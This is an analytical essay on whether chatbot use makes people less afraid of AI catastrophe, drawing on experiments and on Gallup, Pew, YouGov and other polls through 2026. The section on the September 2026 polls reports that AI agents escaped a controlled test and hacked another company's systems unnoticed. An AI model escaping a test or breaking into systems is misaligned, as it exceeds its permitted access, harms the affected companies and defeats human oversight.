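### Experiments since 2025

No published experiment seems to have assigned people to use a model or agent from 2025 or 2026 and then measured their belief in AI catastrophe. Recent studies come close in different ways.

*Safety Nudges* (2026) added warnings about AI's risks to people's chatbot sessions and asked about their views before and after. With the warnings, participants less consistently judged the chatbots' answers to be correct, but their overall trust in chatbots didn't change. Thirteen said their view of chatbots' trustworthiness had stayed the same. If people can start doubting individual answers without losing trust in chatbots overall, a long run of good answers might also leave their wider views unchanged.

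*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) measured participants' views on AI before and after they read a set of articles, whereas the British experiment had no before-and-after measurement. One set of articles, labelled "Doomsday", stressed severe, large-scale risks from AI. Because the researchers assigned people to read about AI rather than use it, the experiment can show whether alarming articles change people's views, but not whether regular users have become harder to alarm.

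In *How Do People Reason about Social Protection in the Age of AI?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Emmenegger, two of whom were on the original British team, examine how people weigh expert forecasts against their own experience with AI. The outcome is again social policy. The same question would be as interesting for catastrophe, since someone who has heard experts warn of extinction but has had pleasant experiences with a chatbot must decide which to trust.

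### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would recruit people who rarely or never use chatbots and first measure their views. The researchers would then randomly offer some of them a year's subscription to a current assistant, with a small payment for each week they used it on at least five days. Participants would choose their own tasks, because assigned tasks would make the use feel less voluntary. Another group would get an always-on agent, to test whether feeling less in control cancels out any calming effect.

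The control group should receive the same payments and an equally appealing subscription that involves no AI, such as one for crosswords. Otherwise, gratitude for a gift could look like comfort with AI. A newspaper subscription would be a bad choice because its readers would see more stories about AI than other participants would.

A year is long enough for new models to come out and probably for a few alarming incidents to occur. Surveys after one month, six months and twelve months would show whether most of the change comes early, as it usually does with habituation. Another survey six months after the payments end could show whether the change lasts. A separate polling company should run these surveys as general questionnaires about national problems, on days unrelated to any task. People would then have less reason to please the researchers and would be less likely to answer just after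 a chatbot had helped them.

The survey would define an AI catastrophe for everyone in the same words, then measure three outcomes:

- Dread: how frightening the person finds the prospect, from 0 to 10.
- Judged likelihood: the chance that AI far more capable than people arrives this century, and the chance that it causes a catastrophe if it does.
- Priority: where the person ranks AI catastrophe among ten national problems. Job losses from AI would be a separate item on the list, so that people like Marta don't have to express worry about work as worry about extinction.

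Asking about likelihood in two parts would identify people who become both more impressed by AI and less afraid of it. It would also help to ask how familiar and controllable people find both the assistant and a much more capable system. If only the assistant came to feel controllable, the claim would fail at the step from the assistant to more capable systems.

Some people would ignore the free assistant, and some of the control group would start using one anyway. Researchers should still compare everyone offered the assistant with everyone offered crosswords, because leaving out people who didn't follow their assignment would reintroduce selection bias. Suppose regular use reaches 70% in the assistant group and 20% in the control group, and average dread ends up 0.2 points lower in the assistant group. The offer then led half of the assistant group to use an assistant, so if it changed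 dread only through use, it lowered dread among those people by about 0.4 points (0.2 divided by 0.5).

The experiment would have to be large. If regular use shifts dread by a tenth of a standard deviation, an experiment in which everyone did as assigned would need about 1,570 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the shift. With the half-effective offer above, the measured difference would be half as large, so the experiment would need four times as many people, or about 6,270 per group. Adjusting for each person's starting answers could cut that to roughly 4,000, if those answers correlate at 0.6 with the later ones. If a quarter then dropped out, as in the Microsoft-led study, the researchers would need to recruit about 5,400 people per group.

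At the end of the year, half of each group could read alarming articles like the "Doomsday" one. Habituation to AI should make regular users react less strongly than the control group, even if both groups gave the same answers beforehand.

Researchers can't assign people who already use chatbots every day to start, but they could pay some of them to stop for three months. If daily use has made them less afraid of AI catastrophe, some of that fear should return during the break. The people willing to stop for a small payment would probably be those who rely on chatbots least, so the payment would need to be generous.

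## Surveys that compare users with non-users

In 2026, Gallup and Microsoft surveyed at least 1,000 people in each of 37 countries about how often they used AI and how it made them feel. In *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, Diego-Rosell (2026) reports that optimism outweighed concern across these countries, although people in Western countries were very worried.

Cave reports in *Many countries are optimistic about AI, poll finds* that 68% of daily users in the United States were worried about AI, compared with 80% of less frequent users and 74% of people who had never used it. In almost every country, the heaviest users were the least anxious, as the habituation claim predicts. It is harder to explain why less frequent users in the United States were more worried than people who had never used AI.

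### Why occasional users don't fit

Less frequent users were 6 points more worried than people who had never used AI. If familiarity steadily reduced worry, they would have fallen between never-users and daily users. They should even have been close to daily users, since habituation is usually fastest at the start.

According to Cave, 23% of Americans used AI daily, 32% had never used it, and the other 45% used it less than daily. Weighting the user groups by these shares gives about 76% of all users who were worried, compared with 74% of never-users, so people who had used AI were no less worried than those who hadn't.

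If Gallup interviewed about 1,000 Americans, it had roughly 230 daily users, 450 less frequent users and 320 never-users. With groups that small, the 6-point gap between never-users and either group of users could easily be due to chance. The 12-point gap between daily and less frequent users probably isn't, since its margin of error is about 7 points, or somewhat more after weighting.

One possible explanation is that AI alarms people when they first try it and calms them once they use it every day. Another is that people who were less worried to begin with are more likely to become daily users. If the calmest people who try a chatbot are also the keenest, and start using it daily while the rest use it occasionally, daily users will be less worried than occasional users even though nobody's worry has changed. Never-users may also include people who worry little about AI because they have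 hardly thought about it.

Familiarity with AI had a good chance of affecting answers to Gallup's question, because the question was about the kind of AI that users know best. Lau and Nugroho explain in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that Gallup defined AI by naming specific tools and common uses, such as writing text and answering questions. In test interviews, people mostly took AI to mean chatbots anyway. Users' comfort with chatbots could therefore affect their answers without having to extend to a different hazard.

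However, respondents could only say yes or no to feeling worried, so a partial drop in worry would not show. The "daily" group may also combine people with different views, because in the test interviews, people who used AI several times a day felt very differently about it from people who used it once a day.

### Use and worry in different countries

Singapore fits the habituation claim well. Crónica's *Estudio global revela optimismo hacia la IA* (2026) reports that 79% of people there had used AI, 46% used it daily, and 77% thought it would help their country. In the United States, about 68% had used AI, but only 36% saw it as mostly helpful. In Vietnam, only 12% used AI daily, but more than 90% thought it would improve daily life. Malawi, where 3% had used AI, was among the least optimistic countries.

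*Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that positive feelings generally rose with adoption across countries, but that Western countries were a large exception. Among people who had heard of AI, the share who were worried was highest in the United States (74%), followed by the Netherlands (67%), Canada (64%), the United Kingdom (63%), New Zealand (61%) and Ireland (60%), according to Punto Informatico's *Gli americani hanno paura dell'AI, ma la usano*. Gallup calls this the "Paradox of the Worried West". Within these countries, daily users were still the least afraid.

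Differences in use can't explain why Americans worry so much. If every American became a daily user and worried as much as today's daily users do, the share who worry would fall from 74% to 68%. The United States would still rank just above the Netherlands, where many people have never used AI or use it only occasionally.

People in different countries also hear different things about AI. Husan Chahal, a researcher quoted by Cave, said that many governments, especially in Asia, present AI mainly as a tool for economic development. Americans have heard company insiders warn that it could end all life. Gallup's researchers suspect that people in Egypt and Palestine, the only other places where negative feelings outweighed positive ones, may have been reacting partly to wider stress. Bad news may also worry people who use AI heavily. Edward Lim, who works for a start-up network in Vietnam, told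 Cave that concern was growing in Singapore as stories spread about AI agents going rogue, though this was only his impression.

The positive results also depend on counting curiosity as a positive feeling, though people can be curious about something that frightens them. On average, 72% of people said they felt curious, happy or excited about AI, and 41% felt worried, sad or angry. Curiosity was the most common feeling, at 64%, compared with 39% for happiness and 34% for excitement. A spring 2025 Pew Research Center survey in 25 countries found that people were, on balance, more concerned than excited about AI's growing presence in daily life.

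### When worry competes with enthusiasm

Some surveys find a much bigger gap between users and non-users than Gallup's 2026 survey did. In figures published by Google, which sells AI products, 14% of people who used AI a lot were more concerned than excited, compared with 31% of users in general and 71% of non-users. The gap between heavy users and non-users was 57 points, compared with 6 points between American daily users and never-users in Gallup's survey.

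The surveys covered different people, but the form of the question probably matters too. Marta, the bookkeeper, and a neighbour who has never used a chatbot might both rate their worry about AI at 6 out of 10, while Marta rates her excitement at 8 and her neighbour rates it at 3. If a pollster makes them choose between "excited" and "concerned", only the neighbour will say "concerned". If the pollster asks about each feeling separately, both will say they are worried.

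Some people feel both hope and worry about AI. When Gallup was testing its questions in South Africa, a businessman proudly called ChatGPT his company's 15th employee, but he also said, "This thing is gonna kill us". Because of answers like his, Gallup dropped a question that made people choose between hope and worry, and asked about each feeling separately.

In 2025, Gallup also asked people to choose whether AI is just another advance that people will learn to use for good, or is very different from earlier technologies and "threatens to harm humans and society". BetaNews' *Half of Americans think AI is a threat, the other half don't* (2025) reports that 49% chose each answer. Among daily users of generative AI, 71% called it just another advance, compared with 35% of never-users. If about 2% of each group gave no answer, roughly 27% of daily users and 63% of never-users called it a threat.

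This is the closest any of these surveys comes to comparing users and non-users on whether AI threatens humanity. But "harm" need not mean extinction. Each answer also combines a view about how new AI is with a view about whether it will do harm, so people who considered AI revolutionary and wonderful, or ordinary and harmful, had no answer to choose.

In the same survey, Gallup also compared people who did and didn't use smart devices, such as robotic vacuum cleaners and fitness trackers. Users of these devices were about 20 points more likely to believe that AI would benefit people. People learn very little about ChatGPT from using such devices, and even less about a system that could escape human control. Most of that 20-point gap probably exists because people who like technology buy gadgets and also think well of AI. The same preference could account for much of the 36-point gap for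 generative AI.

### Privacy, trust and danger to humanity

For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed about 1,300 American adults in February and March and again in June and July, asking about particular harms as well as AI's overall effect. The center counted people as non-users if they hadn't used AI in the past month, light users if they had used it up to "a few times", and heavy users if they had used it "many times" or almost every day. These are the summer results for the effects respondents expected over the next ten years.

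| View of AI | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Very negative effect on the US | 34% | 21% | 13% |
| Very or somewhat negative effect on the US | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Not sure about its effect on the US | 15% | 7% | 5% |
| Negative effect on children's safety online | 66% | 63% | 55% |
| Negative effect on jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Negative effect on privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |
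| Very negative effect on privacy and data security | 51% | 46% | 39% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 71% | 70% | 63% |

None of the questions was about catastrophe. The closest was whether AI's effect on the country will be very negative. Anyone who expects AI to kill a large part of humanity within ten years would surely say yes. Non-users were more than twice as likely as heavy users to say yes, a difference too large to be due to chance. But most people who said yes probably had something less drastic in mind.

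Heavy users were just as likely as non-users to expect harm to jobs and privacy. They differed mainly in expecting more benefits. In the spring survey, 72% of heavy users thought AI would help medical research, compared with 31% of non-users. Someone can therefore become more positive about AI overall without thinking that any particular danger is less likely. If belief in catastrophe follows the same pattern as belief in harm to privacy, it may barely differ between users and non-users. However, heavy users were less likely than non-users to expect a very negative effect on privacy, which gives some support to the habituation claim.

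Age probably doesn't explain the gap in overall views. Older adults use AI less but are also less negative about it, so comparing people of the same age would, if anything, show a wider gap.

Users and non-users differ far more in how much they trust AI than in how much they worry about it. In Gallup's 2026 survey, 45% of American daily users trusted AI to give accurate information, compared with 8% of people who had never tried it. That 37-point gap is about six times the gap in worry. Understandably, people who distrust a chatbot's answers seldom use one. But trusting its answers is not a reason to think AI can't cause a catastrophe.

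Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Perceptions of Generative AI Conversational Agents*, measured trust and perceived risk in the same people. In December 2024, they asked 123 Americans how likely chatbots were to produce harmful outputs, such as false information or threatening language. They deliberately left out large-scale and indirect risks, which people can't observe in a single conversation.

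The researchers sorted participants into three groups by their answers, including "hesitant skeptics", who trusted chatbots least and saw the most risk, and "confident adopters", who trusted them and saw very little risk. After the researchers adjusted for traits such as age, education and income, people who used chatbots more than once a week had about three times the odds of being confident adopters and about a quarter of the odds of being hesitant skeptics.

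The third group, the "cautious trusters", trusted chatbots about as much as the confident adopters did but saw more risk, so trust and a sense of safety don't always go together. The study was small, and only 2.4% of participants had never used a chatbot, so it mostly compares frequent users with occasional ones.

In June, YouGov (2025) asked 1,112 American adults about both AI use and extinction. About a third used AI tools at least weekly, and 27% of these people expected AI to have a negative effect on society. The figure for all adults was 47%, which implies about 56% for the people who used AI less often or not at all. YouGov also found that 43% of adults were somewhat or very concerned that AI would end the human race, but its article doesn't give separate figures for users. A comparison of the roughly 360 weekly users with the other 750 people could have detected a gap in concern of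 about nine points.

No national survey seems to have published answers about extinction broken down by how often respondents use chatbots. The best substitute may be the control group in Haslberger and colleagues' British experiment, which showed an 8-point gap between weekly and less frequent ChatGPT users. That comparison leaves out people who had never used ChatGPT.

### Worry as a reason to avoid AI

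"The biggest unanswered question is causality," Diego-Rosell told Gault. Many non-users say their attitude came first. In a University of South Carolina survey, lack of trust was the main reason people gave for avoiding ChatGPT. Daily Sabah reports on a Gallup survey of workers who could use AI at their company but didn't. About four in ten said they were ethically opposed to it, and similar shares were worried about data privacy or doubted AI would help them. The most common reason, at 46%, was that they preferred their current way of working, which may have nothing to do with fear.

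Worried people avoiding AI could plausibly account for the whole 6-point gap in Gallup's American data, where 74% of never-users and 68% of daily users were worried. Oil & Energy's *New Poll Finds Americans Use AI but Don't Trust It* reports that 29% of non-users gave worry about AI's effect on society as a reason for not using it. If 29 of every 100 never-users in Gallup's data stayed away for that reason, 45 of the remaining 71 were worried, or 63%, which is lower than the rate among daily users. This rough calculation combines two different polls and takes people's stated reasons at face value.

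Stephany and Duszynski (2026) argue in *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* that worry affects use, based on data from 9,172 people in two British government surveys in 2023 and 2024. About 21% of men and 16% of women used generative AI for personal purposes at least once a week, a gap of about 5 points. The gap was 17 points among people who thought AI was a risk to mental health and just under 5 points among people who were optimistic about AI's effect on society.

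Stephany and Duszynski then built statistical models to predict who used generative AI frequently. They gave each person a risk score based on whether they saw AI as a danger to mental health, the environment, privacy or jobs. This score was the best or second-best predictor of women's use in every age group, ahead of some conventional predictors such as education. But the models weren't very accurate. Given one person who was a frequent user and one person who wasn't, they would correctly pick the frequent user 61% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

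The researchers also matched people in the 2023 survey with similar people in the 2024 survey. Among women aged 18 to 35, greater optimism about AI's effect on society was associated with a rise in AI use from 14% to 34%. The rise among young men, from 22% to 38%, could be due to chance.

Stephany and Duszynski warn that their results don't prove that worry reduces use. They surveyed each person only once, and the results would look similar if using AI made young women more optimistic. Their main contribution is to show that avoiding AI can be a reasonable response to its risks, not just a sign of poor skills or low confidence. That makes it harder to assume that users are calmer because they use AI.

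Selection may be weaker for fear of catastrophe than for the worries in the risk score. People worried about privacy can protect it by not giving chatbots their data, but avoiding chatbots doesn't protect people from extinction, so those who fear it have less reason to stay away. They might still avoid chatbots because they dislike AI or don't want to support the companies that make it.

### Gender, education and work

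Women are less likely than men to use generative AI and often worry more about it, so gender could produce part of the gap between users and non-users, though probably not much of it. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 36% of men and 28% of women used generative AI at least weekly. Suppose 68% of men and 80% of women are worried, and using AI doesn't change how worried they are. Then 73.3% of weekly users and 74.4% of everyone else would be worried, a gap of about one point. The difference in worry between men and women would have to be implausibly large to create a wide gap between users and non-users.

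Education and news could hide a calming effect instead. Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026) reports that, in about half of the 37 countries surveyed that year, people who had heard a lot about AI were more likely than others to expect job losses. In many middle-income countries, more educated people were also more likely to expect them, largely because less educated people were more often unsure. In the Annenberg survey, 65% of heavy users had heard a lot or a great deal about AI, compared with 26% of non-users. If bad news about AI makes people more worried, heavy users might be calmer still had they heard as little as non-users.

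Some people use AI for work whether or not they like it. Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* (2026) reports that 28% of 23,717 employees surveyed that February used AI in their jobs daily or weekly. Gallup's 2026 survey counts employed people as daily users if they use AI every day at work or at home, so its daily users include both enthusiasts and people whose employers leave them little choice.

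Studying people who are required to use AI at work could help show whether using it reduces fear or whether less fearful people are more likely to use it. Researchers could compare employees whose company introduced AI in January with similar employees whose company waited until December, since neither group chose the date. But being made to use AI can make people fear for their jobs, so it might raise that worry while lowering their fear of catastrophe.

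A simple comparison of the Annenberg results on job worries is misleading because non-users were less likely to have a job. In the spring, 31% of heavy users and 26% of non-users were worried about losing their job or some of their hours because of AI. But 43% of non-users weren't working, compared with 26% of heavy users. Among people who had a job, non-users were more likely to be worried (about 46%, compared with about 42% of heavy users).

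### How the two groups change as adoption grows

People who hadn't used AI were fairly typical in 2023 but are less so now. NORC (2026) found that the share of Americans who never used AI in their everyday lives fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% that November. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that weekly use of large language models, the technology behind chatbots, rose from 52% of adults in early 2025 to 65% in May 2026.

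So many people use AI that pessimism about it can't be confined to those who avoid it. Rainie and Anderson found that 69% of adults expected AI to weaken the bonds between people. Even if all the other adults agreed, more than half of weekly users must have agreed too. Yet only 13% of users said they always or very often felt anxious when they thought about AI, and only 9% felt threatened.

People who are calm about AI may start using it sooner than people who are worried. As adoption grows, users can then be less worried than non-users at every date, even if using AI never changes anyone's mind.

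| | First survey | Second survey | Third survey |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Calm users | 16 | 30 | 42 |
| Worried users | 4 | 15 | 28 |
| Calm non-users | 34 | 20 | 8 |
| Worried non-users | 46 | 35 | 22 |
| **Share of users who are worried** | 20% | 33% | 40% |
| **Share of non-users who are worried** | 58% | 64% | 73% |
| **Share of everyone who is worried** | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Users are much calmer than non-users in all three surveys. The share who are worried rises in both groups, although no individual becomes more worried. Between the first two surveys, 14 calm people and 11 worried people start using AI. They are more worried on average than the existing users and calmer than the remaining non-users, so their move raises the worried share in both groups. A researcher who looked only at the group figures could wrongly conclude that AI calms its users and that the whole population is becoming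 more afraid.

Some people also stop using AI or use it less. In the Annenberg surveys, the share of adults who hadn't used AI in the past month rose from 16% in the spring to 21% in the summer. Over the same months, the share of non-users who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country rose from 46% to 54%. Among light users it fell from 47% to 40%, and among heavy users from 34% to 29%. The share among all adults hardly changed.

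Changes of this size in such small groups could be due to chance. They could also have happened because some worried light users stopped using AI and were counted as non-users in the later survey. The Annenberg Public Policy Center could check this, because 1,241 people took part in both surveys. Its report gives the average change in their attitudes, but doesn't say whether people who started or stopped using AI changed differently from the rest.

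## National polls from 2021 to 2026

On most questions in repeated national polls, Americans as a whole have not become calmer about AI since ChatGPT came out. The polls can show this because the national total stays the same when someone starts using chatbots without changing her mind about AI.

### Concern and excitement

Pew Research Center asks people whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. The table combines these results, from Pew's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*, with Pew's separate figures for ChatGPT use.

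| Year | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | Use ChatGPT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | – |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | – |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 18% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 23% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 34% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 44% |

Almost all of the rise in concern came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Since then, concern has stayed within two points of 52%, while ChatGPT use has more than doubled.

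People's own experience of ChatGPT can't account for the jump in 2023. If the 82% of adults who didn't use it had been as concerned as the whole country was in 2022, they would have contributed 31 points to the total (82% of 38%). The other 21 points would have had to come from users, who made up only 18% of adults. So many people must have become more concerned without using ChatGPT, probably because of what they heard about it.

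A change in Pew's wording may have contributed to the rise since 2021. Roser (2026) points out in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* that Pew's 2021 question began with a short definition and referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs". Pew still reports the results as one trend.

The flat trend since 2023 doesn't rule out habituation, because the question measures the balance between two feelings. Suppose someone rates both her concern and her excitement at 6 out of 10 and answers "equally". After a year of using a chatbot, her excitement has fallen to 4 and her concern to 5, so she now answers "more concerned than excited", although she is less concerned than before. Sam Altman described this kind of fading excitement when he said that wonders become routine.

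The Quinnipiac University Poll asks whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%, and the share expecting more harm than good rose from 44% to 55%. Some of the increase in expected harm probably came from people who had been undecided, since the share without an opinion fell from 18% to 11%.

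Quinnipiac's figures also raise doubts about the first step of the habituation claim, that use makes AI familiar. In April 2025, 47% of adults said they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI. A year later, 45% did, even though use had grown. The share who felt that AI affected their daily lives a lot or somewhat also fell slightly, from 53% to 50%. People may get used to a tool without feeling that they know more about the technology behind it.

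YouGov found that the share of Americans expecting AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025, then levelled off at 46% in a poll that ended on 2 April 2026 (YouGov, 2026). Between June 2025 and the 2026 poll, the share using AI tools at least once a week grew from 32% to 37%.

### Younger and older adults

Pew's total has been steady since 2023, but there were large changes in opposite directions among age groups. The next table gives the share of each age group who were more concerned than excited, from Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb*.

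| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 18–29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

Adults under 30 use AI the most, and their concern rose by 13 points between 2023 and 2026. If use were the main influence on concern, theirs should have fallen first. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026) reports that they are also the most likely to expect AI to be bad for them personally.

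More worried teenagers turning 18 can't alone explain the increase. About a quarter of the 18–29 group changes in three years, as people aged 27 to 29 leave and people aged 15 to 17 enter. If the remaining three-quarters had stayed at 42%, about 94% of the newcomers would have had to be more concerned than excited. Many people already in the group must have changed their minds.

Worry about jobs is a likely reason. Pew Research Center reports that the share of adults under 30 who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States over the next 20 years rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in June 2026. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that, in a September 2026 poll, people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways. A young person who gets a lot of help from a chatbot could become more worried about AI because it does entry-level work so well.

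Among people aged 50 to 64, concern fell from 59% to 47%. Changes in who belongs to the age group account for only about two points of that drop. The decline is the best sign of habituation in Pew's series, since many people in this group still work and may have started using chatbots in their jobs during those years. But Pew's figures don't show whether concern fell among the people who started using chatbots.

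The age pattern also reverses when the question is about extinction. In April 2023, 60% of adults under 30 and 30% of those aged 65 and over told YouGov that they were concerned about AI ending the human race. On Pew's question that year, the oldest group was more concerned, by 61% to 42%. A trend in answers to one question is therefore a poor guide to the trend in the other.

The age pattern is reversed in Russia. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* reports an online poll of 1,800 adults from 3 to 6 November 2026, in which 59% said fears of AI escaping human control were justified rather than exaggerated. The share was 49% among people under 30 and 68% among people over 60. Age is linked to politics, work and news as well as to chatbot use, so it can't replace a measure of chatbot use in a test of the habituation claim.

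### Concern about the end of the human race

Since 2023, YouGov has asked Americans how concerned they are, if at all, "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". The figures below combine the "very" and "somewhat" concerned responses.

| Date of poll | Concerned |
|---|---:|
| 3 April 2023 | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 36% |
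| March 2025 | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 43% |

YouGov (2023) ran the first poll, of 20,810 adults. Just before the extinction question, it asked about an open letter in which technology leaders warned of "profound risks to society and humanity". Critics objected that this could have alarmed people, so YouGov ran another poll that week with the letter question placed later. The second poll also listed AI alongside eight other possible causes of extinction and let people answer that extinction by AI was impossible. YouGov didn't ask the 10% who chose that answer how concerned they were. The result was again 46%, so neither the question order nor the lack of an "impossible" option in the first poll seems to have mattered much.

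The word "concerned" is a bigger difficulty. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it* objects that the question is ambiguous. Some people may take into account how unlikely they think extinction is when they report their concern, while others may report how bad they think it would be. Concern and judged likelihood can differ widely. In YouGov's second April poll, 62% of Americans thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to end humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it. For AI the two figures happened to be close, with 44% thinking it likely and 46% concerned.

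Concern is also milder than fear. In spring 2026, YouGov gave people a list of feelings about advances in AI, and 47% chose "concerned" while 23% chose "scared". People who tell a pollster they are somewhat concerned about human extinction can feel very little dread.

### The fall between 2023 and 2024

Concern about extinction fell by 10 points between April 2023 and the end of 2024, when it stood at 36%. That drop is too large to be chance. YouGov (2023) had already recorded a small decline, to 43%, by November 2023. The 36% figure comes from a poll of 1,110 adults that MarketingProfs describes. If answers of "concerned" partly reflect dread, dread probably fell too.

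Chatbot use is unlikely to have caused most of that fall. In the summer of 2024, about 33% of adults used any chatbot. Even if all of them had started since April 2023 and nobody else's concern had changed, their concern would have had to fall by 30 points to lower the national figure by 10. The half-hour British experiment by Haslberger and colleagues found an effect only a third as large as that 30-point drop, on a milder question about AI as a threat.

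News about the open letter is a better explanation. YouGov ran both April polls shortly after more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed it, and attention then faded. People could also have become used to warnings about AI, as Scott Alexander fears they will, without using the technology.

Later polls also fit the chatbot explanation badly. ChatGPT use grew by only 5 percentage points between Pew's 2023 and 2024 surveys, while concern about extinction was falling. It grew by 11 points over the following year, but concern rose from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June. Given YouGov's sample sizes, that rise in concern is barely large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation.

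YouGov's April 2023 poll is also one of the few national polls to report concern about extinction by how often people use AI, though its usage question covered AI tools in general rather than chatbots. Among people who used them somewhat or very often, 63% were concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. This is the opposite of what the habituation claim predicts. Age can't explain the difference unless almost all the frequent users were young, because even among adults under 30, only 60% were concerned.

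People who took up AI tools that early may have read more about AI, including the warnings. In the late 2024 poll, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% of all respondents. As AI tools spread to people who don't follow the subject, the link between use and concern could weaken or reverse even if using the tools changed no one's views.

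Careless answers are another possible explanation, though the responses about nuclear weapons are evidence against it. YouGov recruits from a panel that anyone can join, and Roser leaves such polls out of his comparison. He cites one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, while Pew found 3% when it put the same question to a randomly recruited panel. Someone who clicks "yes" to everything would look like a frequent AI user who fears extinction, but would also claim to fear nuclear weapons. Frequent users and never-users hardly differed on that question (70% and 69%).

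Much of the growth in concern since 2023 is among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. If liberals are about a quarter of adults, their shift alone would raise the national figure by about 5 points.

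Chatbot use could explain this split only if chatbots frightened liberals and left conservatives unmoved, or if the two groups used them very differently. A simpler explanation is that AI risk has become a political issue. Republicans have heard Donald Trump call the warnings a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The split is also roughly what we would expect from Kahan's nanotechnology experiment, in which the same information pushed people with different values in opposite directions.

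### How much a calming effect would change the total

National polls would struggle to detect a calming effect of the size that other studies suggest. Suppose that use accounts for the whole 8-point gap between weekly and less frequent ChatGPT users in the British experiment's control group, and that taking up ChatGPT has the same effect on Americans. Since use grew by 26 points between 2023 and 2026, the national share who see AI as a serious threat to humanity would then have fallen by

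0.26 × 8 ≈ 2.1 points.

News that made one more adult in 50 see AI as a threat would cancel this out. Sampling error could also hide it. Pew's June 2026 survey had 3,488 respondents, and two surveys of that size can easily differ by 2 or 3 points by chance. Chatbot use would have to make new users about 12 points less likely to be worried to produce a 3-point fall among all adults. YouGov's samples are smaller, at about 1,100 people, so a change between two of them has to reach almost 6 points to be distinguishable from chance. That would require an effect of about 22 points among new users.

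The same arithmetic limits how much habituation could change national opinion. If using chatbots lowers the share of people who see a threat by 8 points, then going from no one using them to everyone using them would lower the national figure by 8 points. Concern among liberals rose by more than twice that in about three years.

The effect could be larger than calculated if long-time users keep getting calmer. If the 18% of adults who already used ChatGPT in 2023 became another 8 points less likely to see a threat over the next three years, the national figure would fall by a further 1.4 points, for a total of 3.5. But responses usually fade fastest at the start, so a second drop as large as the first would be surprising.

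### The polls of September 2026

Americans heard an unusual amount about dangerous AI in the weeks before the September polls. Over the summer, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems, which neither company noticed at first. In early September, a researcher at Anthropic, a major OpenAI competitor, resigned over fears that AI could wipe out humanity. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of that within ten years at more than 10%. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* recounts these events and reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 69% of people said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown.

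The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports a survey of 2,064 adults that the research firm Public First conducted for Politico from 13 to 15 September. Some 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk of it and 26% a moderate risk, a total of 63%. The share who thought destruction almost certain was 17% among each main party's 2024 voters, but 72% of those on the left and 61% of those on the right saw at least a moderate risk.

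The 63% figure is easy to misread. People had judged the size of a risk, but Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* presented their answers as fear. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) is closer to the question, but people may still mean different things by "moderate". One person may use the word for a 2% chance of human extinction because the outcome is so bad, while another may reserve it for 30%.

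Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", including 38% who were very concerned. The wording is much weaker than YouGov's, because an AI can threaten human survival without ending it, and respondents need very little certainty to think that it "could potentially" do so. The gap between YouGov's 43% in June 2025 and Quinnipiac's 73% therefore doesn't show that concern rose by 30 points.

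Even after a summer in which an AI system had escaped a test, 52% of people Quinnipiac polled were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity than about AI agents doing so on their own. Another 33% were more concerned about the agents.

In October, ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked 2,545 adults about AI risks. A third saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI, while 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 65% saw a high risk to many jobs, according to The Pulse of NH. Among Democrats, 40% saw a high risk of extinction, compared with 24% of Republicans. The next table shows these results alongside the poll that The Argument, an online magazine, took before the summer.

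| Poll | Date in 2026 | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---:|
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
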